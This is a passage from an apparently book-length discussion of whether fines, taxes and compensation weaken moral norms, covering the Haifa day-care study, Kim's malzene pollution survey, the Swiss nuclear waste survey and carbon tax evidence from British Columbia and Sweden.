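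Another of their experiments gave some support to this explanation. People answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat NIS 60, and some could also earn NIS 0.10 for each correct answer. Those offered the extra payment did worse than those who weren't, as if the tiny sum had made them see a duty as a bad deal. But the payment rewarded effort, so the result is only indirect evidence about fines.

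Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either explanation.

### Fear or conscience

Only the conscience explanation involves crowding out. A parent who comes late because she no longer fears expulsion wasn't acting on moral or social motives before, so the most famous example of crowding out may not be one.

The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. If parents had lost their fear, the owner could have solved the problem by announcing that children would lose their place after a fifth late pick-up. If parents had lost their scruples, this threat would restrain the worst latecomers, but everyone else would still feel entitled to pay for the first four. A company with no conscience could also lose its fear. It may have been careful because it didn't know how harshly the government would react to an accident, and it may relax on learning that the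 government will only send a bill.

The timing fits the fear explanation slightly better. Parents who were testing how much lateness the owner would tolerate would come late a little more often each week as nothing happened to them, which matches the gradual rise after week 5. If the notice had turned a favour into a service overnight, lateness should have jumped, although parents may have needed time to see that others were buying. Fear also explains the last four weeks more easily, because cancelling a fine doesn't make an owner look stricter. The conscience explanation implies that parents lost their guilt within a few weeks and then showed no sign of recovering it in the four weeks after the fine.

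The notice itself may have contributed. It said that "some parents have been coming late", which let punctual parents know that others were less careful, and it did not mention the teachers.

### Whether the records were reliable

In 2005, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein questioned whether the experiment could have happened as described, in criticisms that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib. Rubinstein knew Israel as a country "where rules are rarely enforced", so he asked how the researchers had collected their data. He reported that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. He also blamed behavioural economists for publicizing the paper without examining it critically. One summary he quoted described a fine for every minute of lateness, when the fine was flat.

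Barkley Rosser, another economist, replied under Caplan's post that the study might have "some loose ends" but that Rubinstein was overdoing his criticism. He added that other studies showing the same phenomenon would soon appear.

The paper's records may be unreliable. Gneezy and Rustichini started with 12 centres and dropped two because their records were incomplete. The fine also gave staff a reason to write down late parents whom they might previously have let off, since each name was now worth NIS 10 to the owner. But that reason disappeared when the fine ended in week 17, and the count of late parents stayed high.

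Chance is a less likely culprit, even with only ten centres. Lateness rose more at every one of the six centres with the fine than at any of the four without it. There are 210 ways to choose six centres from ten. If the fine had done nothing, the researchers would have had a 1 in 210 chance of picking exactly the six where lateness was going to rise most. (The two missing centres make this a little less certain.)

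Gneezy and Rustichini also repeated the experiment, with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) describes another ten centres over 18 weeks, six of which charged a fine of NIS 10. The managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them and ask about the study. One of the researchers interviewed some parents at random, who said the centres had collected the fines. The amount came from the centres' own association, which advised managers to charge either NIS 10 or nothing.

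Lateness rose at the six centres again and stayed flat at the other four. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. That further rise doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because a selfish parent and a parent who thinks of lateness as a service would both come late more often once it was free.

The new records also covered each family separately, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This is slight evidence against the conscience explanation, because the most punctual families presumably had the most restraint to lose. But frequent latecomers may have had jobs that made an extra half-hour more valuable to them.

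The second experiment makes a fluke less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation. The account is a short note written ahead of a planned fuller analysis, and it is inconsistent about whether the fine began in the fourth or fifth week.

### A French town where fines reduced lateness

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin compared the results with Haifa's in *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) and estimated that late pick-ups fell by about 40 percent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

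The town had designed its fine differently. A working group that included parents and staff spent a year on it and dropped an early idea of a flat €10 for each half-hour. The final charge rose with income, from €1 to €10 for every quarter-hour or part of one. Two parents with two children, each earning the minimum wage of €9.43 an hour before tax, would pay €12 for being an hour late. The group wanted better-off families to pay more for an hour's lateness than they would for an hour of a nanny's time. A family's first delay of up to 15 minutes was free, but the town charged for it retrospectively if the family was late again.

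The town also gave moral reasons for the fine. In its letter to families, it emphasized that lateness strained the staff's own family lives, and the mayor told the council about a parent who had turned up an hour late after being seen out shopping. Only two people wrote to complain. The town warned that it could exclude the children of persistent latecomers, though it had not yet done so.

These figures are rough because only 11 of the 32 centres had complete records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin had to assume that the other 21 were similar. Between January and May, late pick-ups at those 11 centres fell from 271 to 157, though three of the 11 saw an increase. The average delay fell only from 14 minutes to 12.9. There was no comparison group of centres without a fine, so something else might have caused the fall in late pick-ups. But staff may have recorded lateness less carefully in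 2012, before anyone was billing for it, in which case the real fall was larger.

Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the appeal to respect for staff, and the stronger penalties, and they accept that they cannot measure the effect of each separately. Both explanations for the Haifa result also fit this case. The town did not say exactly when it would exclude a child, so parents still had something worse to fear than the fine. It also reminded them that lateness hurt people, which could have kept them feeling obliged to be on time.

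Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa. The Asnières result is closer to Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that a fine works well where nearly everyone complies than to the idea that charges do the most damage where people already behave well.

### Caring and selfish people respond differently

A charge can also make some people behave better and others worse, so the average hides both changes. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2020) tried to distinguish the idea that a fine becomes a price from six other possible causes of crowding out. They paid people for agreeing to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some contracts had no fine for this, some had a small fine, and others had a fine in proportion to the extra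 work. Any fine went to the partner.

Kornhauser and colleagues found that, on average, people did the task equally well under all three contracts, because two effects of the fine cancelled out. When there was a fine, people who tended to care more about others' payoffs did less of the work they had promised, while more selfish people did more.

The effect of a charge would then depend on who has to pay it. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 80 percent of caring people and 40 percent of selfish people keep their promises without a fine, and that a fine changes these rates to 65 and 55 percent. In a group with equal numbers of each, 60 percent keep their promises with or without the fine. In a group where four in five people are caring, the fine cuts the overall rate from 72 percent to 63.

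In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and caring people became more likely to do the work. Kornhauser and colleagues see this as evidence for the conscience explanation. A person can think of the fine as payment for the trouble she has caused when the partner gets the money, but not when a third party does. A simpler possibility is that a partner who receives money has suffered less, so a caring person has less reason to avoid letting him down, however she regards the fine. That would explain the results for the proportional fine better than those for the small one, which didn't cover the extra work.

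Either way, the finding is a problem for a risk levy. Paying the farmer in the earlier example, instead of a foreign treasury, would answer part of her moral complaint, but the developer's managers might then feel they had settled the matter and could stop worrying about her. In Haifa, the parents paid the owner, with whom they had a contract, and the teacher who had to wait got nothing.

Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, also found that people react in opposite ways. In a preregistered online experiment, players could take money from another participant, and in some rounds they had to pay a fixed charge if they did. For one group the charge was a fee, due before they took the money, and for the other it was a fine of the same amount, due afterwards.

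A charge can lead a player to take more without making her more selfish. A player with 200 points who wants to end up equal with someone who has 800 will take 300, leaving each with 500. If taking anything costs her 100 points, she has to take 350, leaving each with 450. Teixeira allowed for this by comparing such a player with one who starts with 100 points, pays no charge, and would also have to take 350 to end up equal.

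Even with this correction, people who took money took more when there was a charge, but other people stopped taking any. More people stopped under the fee than under the fine, so the total amount taken fell under the fee and did not change significantly under the fine. Sandel's distinction between fines and fees would suggest the reverse, although Teixeira varied only the apparent timing of the payment, not whether it expressed disapproval. A risk levy has the same timing as his fee.

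With a charge, players also expected fewer people to take money, but considered it more acceptable to take a large amount. Teixeira sums up the attitude as "if you do, you should make the most of it". A flat charge encourages this, because taking a lot costs no more than taking a little. Haifa's fine had the same fault, since a parent who was already 11 minutes late could stay away another 20 at no extra charge. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups, not how late parents were, so their figures don't show whether parents did this. A charge that rose with the risk would avoid the problem.

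### Studies in which fines simply deterred

*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) adapted the Haifa day-care experiment into a survey that asked people recruited online what they would do. They expected to be late less often with a fine than without one, and they went back to their original answers once the fine was removed. They showed little sign of caring less whether lateness was wrong. A second scenario, about reporting income to the tax authorities, gave similar results.

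The survey is weak evidence against the original finding. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves called it "extremely plausible" that a fine would reduce lateness, and their result became famous because the fine didn't reduce it. People who answer a survey may share that intuition and be just as wrong about how they would behave. They also don't have to face a tired teacher. The survey does show that most people don't immediately think of a fine as permission to be late.

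Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a nudge is (not) enough*, invited 800 students to two online sessions that started at 9 a.m. on consecutive days. The students didn't know that the researchers were interested in their punctuality. Before the second session, some learned that they would get a reward for being on time or a penalty for being late. The incentives improved punctuality both among students who had been punctual on the first day and among those who hadn't.

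The students said they valued punctuality, but only a minority had been on time on the first day. The penalty therefore had less restraint to weaken than it did among the parents in Haifa, who were on time 95 percent of the time. Students who logged on late also didn't keep anyone waiting after work, so there was no obvious favour that the penalty could turn into a service.

### What carries over from Haifa

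The original result probably wasn't a fluke, but people often conclude too much from it. A small fine can make parents late more often when they previously paid nothing and didn't know what else might happen to them for being late. This doesn't show that any charge for doing harm makes people stop caring about the harm. The best evidence that payment weakens conscience comes from the laboratory tests, where it affected only some participants.

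The effect of a fine depends heavily on its size. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have stopped lateness altogether, and they never claimed that fines always backfire. They mention that many American day-care centres announce a large late fee at the start of the year and charge more the longer a parent takes. These centres seemed to have few late pick-ups, though they had not collected data on them. The announcement may also help because parents who know the fee before they enrol have no unwritten understanding for it to replace.

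Governments can already sue or prosecute large companies for some of the harm they do, so a large company that is charged for a risk would usually have less reason to conclude that the charge is the worst penalty it will face. It might still conclude this if the government promised to drop the other penalties in return for payment. An indemnity like Trout's comes close to such a promise.

The Haifa experiment also can't show whether a charge weakens conscience where nobody is checking, a fear raised by Kelman's argument. Every parent who came late knew that a teacher would see it and that the fine would appear on the bill. To test for this effect, researchers would have to look for changes in conduct that the charge doesn't cover. They could check, for example, whether parents who had started paying for lateness also became less considerate towards the teachers in other ways.

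## Whether a charge makes onlookers and those exposed accept the harm

Most of the people who uphold a norm, such as neighbours, customers and voters, never pay the charge. Sandel feared that they would stop objecting once a company paid. On the baseline argument, they have less to complain about when a company pays for its pollution than when it pollutes for free, but they may not see it that way.

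### A made-up pollutant called malzene

Kim, a law professor at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,474 American adults in September and October 2023. The National Opinion Research Center ran the survey on its panel, which it recruits to represent the US population. Before the survey began, Kim registered her predictions and reviewers approved the design. The study appeared in the *Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis* in 2025, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Hajin Kim* page, but the figures below come from her December 2023 draft.

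All participants read that researchers had discovered malzene, an air pollutant from common manufacturing processes that causes asthma and chest pain and harms plants. Malzene doesn't exist, so nobody already had an opinion of it. Kim made its effects fairly mild so that people wouldn't all condemn it as strongly as the scale allowed.

She then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read that there were no rules on malzene. The others read about a mandate that limited each company's emissions, a tax on every ton, or a cap-and-trade market. To make the three rules look equally strict, she gave each the same estimated health benefits ($40 million a year) and costs ($30 million).

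Kim tried to design the study to favor the critics' prediction. The tax group read that companies "have the right to pollute as much as they pay in taxes", and she left out what the government would do with the money. Her main results also exclude participants who failed questions about what they had just read, since people who hadn't noticed the tax couldn't react to it.

Kim measured moral stigma by asking how strongly people believed that emitting malzene was morally bad and shameful, and that a company emitting it had bad moral character. She also asked how harmful they thought malzene was, and how likely they were to act against it, for example by signing a petition or boycotting a company. The table gives average scores out of 100.

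| | Mandate | Tax | Cap and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral stigma of emitting malzene | 62.9 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmfulness of malzene | 80.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| Intention to act against it | 67.1 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| A company that obeys the rule is bad | 43.6 | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| A company that breaks the rule is bad | 69.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

Stigma was about 4 points higher under the tax than under the mandate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 7.8 points higher, which rules out any fall. For cap and trade, the interval runs from 2.4 points lower to 4.6 points higher. Kim's later version of the paper puts the largest plausible fall at 4 percent, which is about 2.4 points on a score of 62.9.

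When Kim weighted the sample to match the US population more closely, the difference between the tax and the mandate was no longer significant. The weighted results therefore don't rule out a very small fall, but a large one, of the kind that would worry Sandel, looks unlikely in either analysis.

### The company that pays and the company that obeys

Kim asked separately about a company that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. The first, Alpha Corp., emits 10 tons of malzene and complies with whichever rule the participant had read about. Its emissions are within its limit under the mandate, and under the other rules it has paid tax or bought permits for all 10 tons.

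People thought worse of Alpha when it had paid. In the mandate group, 44 percent rated it at 50 or more on the badness scale, compared with 58 percent in the tax group and 65 percent in the cap-and-trade group. Kim counts everyone who gave a rating of 50 or more as judging Alpha morally bad. But 50 was the midpoint, labelled "neither agree nor disagree", so some of them may have had no view. The averages in the table don't have this problem, and they differ by about 14 points.

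This shows that the company that pays looks worse, a question the example of the 10-ton factory left open. Kim had predicted this, reasoning that a mandate sets a limit and so implies that pollution below it is fine, while a tax doesn't imply that any amount is acceptable. She expects that the extra stigma would disappear if a government taxed only the pollution above a free allowance.

Beta Corp., her other company, emits 13 tons when it is allowed, or has paid for, only 10. People also thought somewhat worse of Beta under the tax and the market than under the mandate. One possible reason is that a company that could have complied just by paying has less excuse for cheating.

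Critics of charges could use these figures to make a different argument. Beta scored 26 points worse than Alpha under the mandate but 18.5 points worse under the tax, so a company that cares about its reputation gains less by obeying a tax than by obeying a mandate. However, Kim didn't ask about a company that pays tax on 2 tons instead of 10. If people would think much better of a company that did so, a tax could still reward companies for polluting less, even if it did little to reward mere compliance.

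### Compared with no rule at all

A government considering a tax on something companies now do for free needs to know how the tax compares with no regulation. Kim had made no prediction about this, so she treats the comparison as exploratory.

People who read that malzene was unregulated attached about 6 points more stigma to it than the mandate group did, and about 5 points more than the cap-and-trade group. Their score did not differ significantly from the tax group's. The mandate, which critics of pollution charges usually prefer, was therefore associated with the lowest stigma.

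People may worry less about a pollutant once they think the government has dealt with it. If so, any rule that looks effective could weaken the stigma, whether or not it involves payment. Kim notes that this explanation requires people to regard a tax as no better than doing nothing.

This is limited evidence because the differences are small. If people were reacting to government inaction, the group with no regulation should also have been more eager to act against malzene, but it was not clearly so. That group rated malzene about 4 points less harmful than the tax and cap-and-trade groups did. This may be because only people who read about a rule also read that it would bring $40 million in health benefits, which makes the pollutant sound worse.

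### Two reactions that pull in opposite directions

Kim thinks the tax left stigma almost unchanged because it had two opposite effects. The first, which Kelman worried about, is that the tax signals that officials don't consider the pollution very wrong. The second is what Kim calls inadequacy aversion, in which people who think the government's response is too weak may condemn the pollution more strongly, as if to insist that the problem is worse than officials realize.

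To look for both, she asked participants what they thought the government believed about malzene, whether the rule would work, and whether the government should do more. Each possible route from the tax to stigma has two steps. Multiplying the effect of the tax on a belief by the strength of the link between that belief and stigma gives the size of the route, here in standard deviations:

the government thinks malzene is wrong: −0.14 × 0.32 ≈ −0.04

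the rule will work: −0.48 × −0.13 ≈ +0.06

the government should do more: 0.23 × 0.49 ≈ +0.11

One standard deviation of stigma is about 26 points, so the signal lowered stigma by roughly 1 point and the two signs of inadequacy raised it by 4 or 5. The tax affected beliefs about whether the rule would work more than any other belief. People thought a tax would be much less effective than a mandate, even though they had read that both would bring the same health benefits.

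Also contrary to the theory, people who thought a rule was effective were slightly more likely to want the government to do more, once Kim allowed for the other effects. This cancelled about 1 of the added points.

The calculations also depend on an assumption the experiment couldn't test. Kim randomly assigned who read about the tax, so she can say that reading about it changed what people believed about the government, but she did not randomly assign those beliefs. Someone who already thinks malzene is wicked will naturally want the government to do more about it, so people's views of malzene may shape their beliefs about the government rather than the reverse.

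The signal was stronger among people who trusted the government more. In Krawiec's podcast interview *Paying To Pollute with Hajin Kim*, Kim pointed out that this leaves the effect on regulators uncertain. They may trust their colleagues more than the public does, or may know that the government chose a tax only because nothing else would pass.

If she is right about the two effects, the result could differ in a country whose citizens trust their government and think taxes work well. The signal would be stronger there and the outrage weaker, so a tax might reduce stigma in the places that are best at taxing pollution.

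### A Swiss village that refused the money

Kim's participants judged pollution in an imaginary case. People who have to live beside a real danger might react differently to money, especially if they receive it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village considered in 1993 as a site for a nuclear waste store.

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey of about 300 residents. About 51 percent said they would accept a nuclear waste store, although many thought it was dangerous. When the same people were asked to suppose that the Swiss parliament had also decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to about 25 percent.

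The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person a year, and larger offers were no more persuasive than smaller ones. When the interviewers improved the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. This looks like the categorical crowding out that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, since the country had to put it somewhere. An offer of money made accepting it seem like a deal instead, and people who saw it that way didn't find it attractive.

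This survey and the Haifa day-care study have opposite implications for the stigma argument, though writers often cite them together as proof that money corrupts. Critics of charges fear that people will tolerate a harm more easily once somebody has paid for it, but the residents of Wolfenschiessen tolerated it less when offered money. The money weakened their sense that they ought to bear a burden for others, a norm that a company imposing a risk would much rather keep.

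The same people answered both survey questions, minutes apart, so some may have felt they were expected to answer the second differently. A separate group that heard only about the money would have been a better comparison. The payment was also hypothetical, and residents might have refused it in the hope of a better offer. But few accepted when the offer rose, which makes this explanation less likely.

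Others may have taken the money as a sign that the store was more dangerous than they had thought, just as a babysitter's demand for triple pay suggests that the children are difficult. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents about this, few saw a connection between the amount and the risk. But people aren't always aware of why they have become suspicious.

Later votes make the survey harder to interpret. The village voted for the project with compensation on offer, though voters in the wider canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995. When the village voted, residents had a negotiated offer to consider rather than an interviewer's hypothetical one, and they had had more time to think about it. The village vote doesn't refute the survey, because nobody knows how many would have voted yes without the money, but it does show that offering compensation doesn't always lead voters to reject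 a project.

*Are Risk-Benefit Tradeoffs Possible in Siting Hazardous Facilities?* (Kunreuther and Easterling, 1990) describes an earlier American survey about the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year did little to win residents over, but they did not cause the backlash found in the Swiss study. Most Nevadans had never considered it their duty to accept the store, which may be why there was so little support for the offer to reduce.

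The form of the payment may matter more than the amount. Mansfield, Van Houtven and Huber (2002) argued in *Compensating for Public Harms* that communities asked to accept a landfill or similar site may prefer public goods to cash. A new park or clinic serves the community that bears the risk, and residents need not feel they personally took money to endanger their neighbours.

An ordinary risk levy would avoid the problem in Wolfenschiessen because it pays nothing to the people exposed. Paying the farmer in the earlier example, however, might insult her. She might accept a small risk for the sake of new medicines but be angry if offered $10 a year to bear it.

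### Why money can raise outrage

The psychologist Philip Tetlock explains such anger by arguing that people hold some things sacred, such as human life, meaning they refuse to weigh them against money or convenience. He calls trading something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off. People see such a trade as more than a bad bargain and are outraged that anyone would consider it.

In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum either on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for taking longer.

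This fits the Swiss refusals. If taking the money means selling your family's safety, a larger sum doesn't make it more decent, and even considering the offer is shameful. It may also help explain why people disliked Alpha more for paying its tax. Paying to pollute makes the trade between health and money obvious, while a limit of 10 tons involves a similar trade that officials made out of public view.

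Kim found that 82 percent of her participants thought it wrong to have markets in pollution or to let companies pay to pollute. She expected the tax to raise stigma most among people who held this view strongly or who thought of themselves as environmentalists, but it didn't. She suggests that so many people shared the view that there were too few others for a comparison. That is possible, but it leaves the taboo as a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the malzene results.

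Kim also cites evidence that the outrage can fade when an exchange does enough good. In a study by Elías, Lacetera and Macis, some people objected less to paying for kidneys if payment would lead to more transplants. A government could try to reduce objections to a levy by showing that it makes people safer, or by choosing a name that hides the exchange. On the podcast with Krawiec, Kim mentioned that supporters of cap and trade call it "cap and invest", while opponents call it "cap and tax".

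If onlookers condemn a paying company because the payment shocks them, they may condemn it less when the government disguises the payment. Disguising it may therefore make people more likely to accept the harm, as critics of the charge fear.

### Whether people still punish

Boycotting a company or confronting its managers takes more effort than condemning it in a survey. A charge might make people less willing to make that effort, even if their opinions stayed the same.

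Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, tested whether payments make people more accepting of harm. Players could contribute to a project that benefited their group, or keep their money and still benefit from everyone else's contributions. They could then punish one another at their own expense. In some groups, the experimenters also paid players a private reward for contributing. Players in those groups punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than in groups with no reward.

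Suppose, using invented figures, that a free rider normally loses $10 to angry neighbours, and that the experimenters add a $4 reward for contributing. If the neighbours then take only $6 from him, he still loses $10 by free riding, counting the forgone reward, and has no more reason to contribute than before. In the earlier notation, the charge *t* has risen by 4 and stigma *s* has fallen by 4. The onlookers made *s* fall, so a researcher who measured only the free rider's conscience would have missed the change.

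This is the best evidence for the critics among the studies of onlookers, because players gave up real money to punish and the researchers observed them punishing less. But the incentive was a reward for helping, not a charge for harm. Players may have thought that a free rider who missed out on the reward had already lost something, or that people who contributed for money deserved less protection. They might feel differently about a company that makes thousands of people ill and pays a tax on the harm.

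Kim reviews three studies that come closer to testing a charge. In a 2009 experiment by Feldman and Perez, Israeli participants were less outraged by pollution, and less willing to help enforce the rules themselves, under a tax than under more traditional rules. But the polluter in the tax case had paid what it owed, while the other polluters had broken the law. Kim's own data show that this comparison can mislead. Alpha scored 57.1 for badness when it paid its tax, and Beta scored 69.6 when it broke the mandate. Anyone who compared only those two scores would conclude that a tax reduces stigma by more than 12 points, but a like-for-like comparison shows that a tax raises it.

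The other two studies compared fees with fines. Nolan (2017) found that people were as willing to show disapproval of those who took advantage of a shared resource under a fee as under a fine. Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer (2020) found that whether a charge was called a price or a fine made no significant difference to how high people set it or how much others then emitted. Neither result shows whether people would have punished more with no charge, which is the comparison Fuster and Meier made.

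In Kim's survey, the tax group said they were slightly more likely than the mandate group to boycott companies that emitted malzene. This is weak evidence against Fuster and Meier's finding, because Kim's respondents only stated intentions about fictional companies, while Fuster and Meier's players made decisions with their own money. Both findings could hold if people think worse of a company that pays but leave it to the government to respond.

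### One reading and twenty years

Kim's participants read about malzene once and answered within minutes, so the studies measured first reactions. Introducing a tax doesn't make most people excuse the pollution straight away, and offering money to those at risk can make them angrier. None of the studies followed the same onlookers for years under a real charge, so the slow change in attitudes that Kelman and Sandel described remains possible.

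Kim doubts that time would make much difference. She argues that as people got used to a tax, they might see that it works and stop being shocked by it, which would remove two sources of outrage. But they would also stop taking the tax as a sign that the government doesn't care.

These changes may happen at different speeds. Suppose the signal takes away 1 point of stigma and the outrage adds 5. If both fade completely, the tax ends up with the same stigma as the mandate. If the outrage fades in two years and the signal takes twenty, stigma is lower than under the mandate for most of that time, but by at most a point. The larger danger is that the signal grows with repetition, as children learn that companies pay for pollution just as they pay for electricity, and a single reading can't show whether that happens.

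The invented pollutant, malzene, raises a similar problem. People have learned over decades that pollution is bad, and they may have judged malzene by that standard whatever the government did. Kim suggests testing a completely new harm, where the government's first response might do more to shape people's opinions, in either direction.

She expects the choice of rule to make even less difference to ratings of a much deadlier pollutant, because everyone would rate it at 100 however the government regulated it. That is partly a limit of the scale, since two people can both choose 100 when only one of them would protest. Her prediction also assumes that everyone accepts that the pollutant is deadly, and people disagree widely about many catastrophic risks.

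Kim's results give one hint about the long run. More than four in five of her American participants still said that paying to pollute was wrong, even though the number of carbon prices around the world had risen from nine in 2009 to more than 70 by 2023 and California had run its own carbon market for about a decade. This was perhaps the result that surprised her most. But most Americans have never lived under a carbon price, and people can keep disliking a carbon market long after they have stopped worrying about the pollution it permits.

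## How consumers, firms and public bodies have responded to real charges

Drivers in Sweden began paying a carbon tax in 1991, and drivers in British Columbia paid one from 2008 until the province dropped it for consumers in 2025. Economists have used these drivers' fuel purchases to compare a tax with an ordinary price rise. A driver loses the same amount to a 5-cent tax as to a 5-cent rise in the price of oil, but only the tax could lead drivers to think the government accepts burning petrol as long as people pay. If that belief made drivers much less careful, they would cut back less after the tax than after the price rise.

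### Petrol in British Columbia

British Columbia's finance minister announced a carbon tax in February 2008, to the surprise of most residents, and it took effect that July. It added 2.34 cents to a litre of petrol at first and 6.67 cents by 2012. The government returned the revenue through lower income taxes and payments to poorer households.

Rivers and Schaufele (2015), in *Salience of carbon taxes in the gasoline market*, studied petrol sales across Canada's provinces and separated the carbon tax from the rest of the pump price. As Lawley and Thivierge summarize the result in *Refining the Evidence*, a 5-cent carbon tax cut petrol use by 8.4 percent, while a 5-cent rise in the rest of the price cut it by 2.1 percent.

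Their 2013 draft explains how a tax could affect drivers in two ways, by raising the price and by changing how they feel about driving:

change after the tax = response to the higher price + response to the tax itself

−8.4% = −2.1% − 6.3%

Rivers and Schaufele considered two feelings that could produce the last term. With "relief of guilt", a driver who felt bad about her emissions stops worrying once she pays for them, and drives more. This is the crowding out that critics fear, and it would make the last term positive. With "resentment of free-ridership", a driver who would like to cut back for the sake of the climate holds off because other people won't. Once everyone has to pay the tax, she no longer feels like the only one making an effort, and she drives less. Rivers and Schaufele favoured this second explanation because the last term was negative.

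It is uncertain how much more drivers respond to a fuel tax than to an equal price rise. In their draft, which used sales from 1990 onwards, Rivers and Schaufele estimated that a 5-cent tax reduced sales by 12.5 percent and an equal price rise reduced them by 1.8 percent. Their estimate of the carbon dioxide saved over the first four years fell from more than 3.5 million tonnes in the draft to 2.4 million in the published paper. When they used yearly figures instead of monthly ones, they could not rule out that drivers responded equally to the tax and the price rise.

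Vancouver also opened a rapid transit line in 2009, a year after the tax began. According to Lawley and Thivierge, the effect of the tax was no longer statistically significant once Rivers and Schaufele controlled for the new line. Some drivers may also have started filling up across the border in Washington State, which would reduce fuel sales in the province without reducing driving.

Lawley and Thivierge dealt with both problems with more than 100,000 responses to a national survey of household spending between 2001 and 2012. The survey counted petrol bought outside the province and identified households near the new line. They estimated that a 5-cent tax reduced petrol use by 8 percent, 2.9 times as much as an equal price rise. Their most cautious estimate was 5 percent. For the full tax of 6.7 cents, Thivierge puts the reductions estimated by three studies at 7, 10.7 and 11.3 percent.

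The response varied within the province. A 5-cent tax cut petrol use by 12 percent in Vancouver and 10 percent in smaller cities, but Lawley and Thivierge found no evidence of any effect in small towns and rural areas. Opposition to the tax had been strongest in rural and northern areas, where people had few other ways to get around. People there paid the tax and apparently drove as much as before, as one would expect if the tax were a "license to pollute" in the simplest sense. Under the stigma argument, they would have driven more, but there was no sign of that.

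### Petrol in Sweden

Sweden's carbon tax started at $30 per ton of carbon dioxide and had reached $109 by 2004. In *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions*, Andersson (2017) estimated what would have happened without the tax by building a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of other countries chosen so that its transport emissions closely matched Sweden's between 1960 and 1989. Denmark makes up 38 percent of it, Belgium 20 percent and New Zealand 18 percent, with smaller shares for Greece, the United States and Switzerland.

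From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions averaged 10.9 percent less than synthetic Sweden's. To check whether the gap was due to chance, Andersson repeated the exercise for each of the 14 comparison countries as if that country had introduced the taxes. None diverged from its synthetic version as much as Sweden did, relative to how closely the two had matched before 1990.

Sweden had also extended its 25 percent value-added tax to petrol in 1990, so the carbon tax doesn't account for all of the fall in emissions. Andersson used petrol sales and prices from 1970 to 2011 to separate the effects of the two taxes, and attributed a 6.3 percent fall in emissions to the carbon tax alone. In the same data, drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to other changes in the price. The published version, *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (2019), reports the same ratio.

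| Increase in the price of a litre | Fall in petrol use if the carbon tax causes it | Fall if anything else causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, British Columbia (Rivers and Schaufele) | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| 5 cents, British Columbia (Lawley and Thivierge) | 8% | about 2.8% |
| 1 krona, Sweden (Andersson) | about 17% | about 6% |

The Swedish ratio comes from 42 yearly observations of one country, so anything else that discouraged driving as the tax rose could have inflated it. It also covers only petrol, so it doesn't distinguish drivers who switched to diesel from those who gave up driving. The comparison with synthetic Sweden avoids this second problem because it counts emissions from every fuel.

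Sweden also provides some evidence about slow changes in attitudes that a survey can't detect. If paying gradually wore down people's restraint, the gap in emissions between Sweden and its synthetic version should have narrowed. Instead, the effect lasted through fifteen years of paying. The gap was 11.5 percent in 2000 and 12.5 percent in 2005, even though the total petrol tax, after inflation, had stopped rising in 2001. Some of that may reflect habits and cars that people had chosen years earlier, and emissions don't show what Swedes thought about pollution.

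### Why drivers might respond more to a tax

Drivers may notice a tax more than a change in the price of oil, an effect economists call salience. Newspapers and politicians argue about a new tax for months, while the price of oil changes constantly. Canadian petrol stations display prices with tax included, so drivers weren't forgetting to add it, but the publicity could have prompted them to think about how much they drove.

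Drivers may also respond more strongly to a tax because they expect it to last. A commuter who thinks petrol will be cheaper by spring has little reason to change how she travels, but she has a good reason to find another way to work if the government has promised to raise the tax every year. Rivers and Schaufele tested part of this explanation. British Columbia had published its planned increases, so some drivers might have acted from the start as if they were already paying the highest rate. When they recalculated on that assumption, drivers still responded about three times as strongly to the tax as to the market price.

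Salience and permanence may together explain most of the difference, and neither involves morality. Drivers also respond unusually strongly to ordinary petrol taxes, which often pay for roads and involve no appeal to concern about the climate. Rivers and Schaufele cite a study of American petrol taxes by Li, Linn and Muehlegger that found a ratio of 8.1, higher than their own. If people react this way to a tax that funds highways, we have little need to suppose that a carbon tax made them more public-spirited.

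This also limits how strongly the comparison counts against the critics. Suppose that publicity and permanence alone would have cut petrol use in British Columbia by 8 percent, on top of the 2.1 percent from the higher price. Since the actual fall was 8.4 percent, relief of guilt would have added back 1.7 percentage points. The fuel studies make it unlikely that a tax destroys enough restraint to outweigh its other effects, but they could easily miss a smaller loss. There may also have been little restraint to lose, since few drivers in 2008 felt ashamed of buying petrol.

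### Plastic bags

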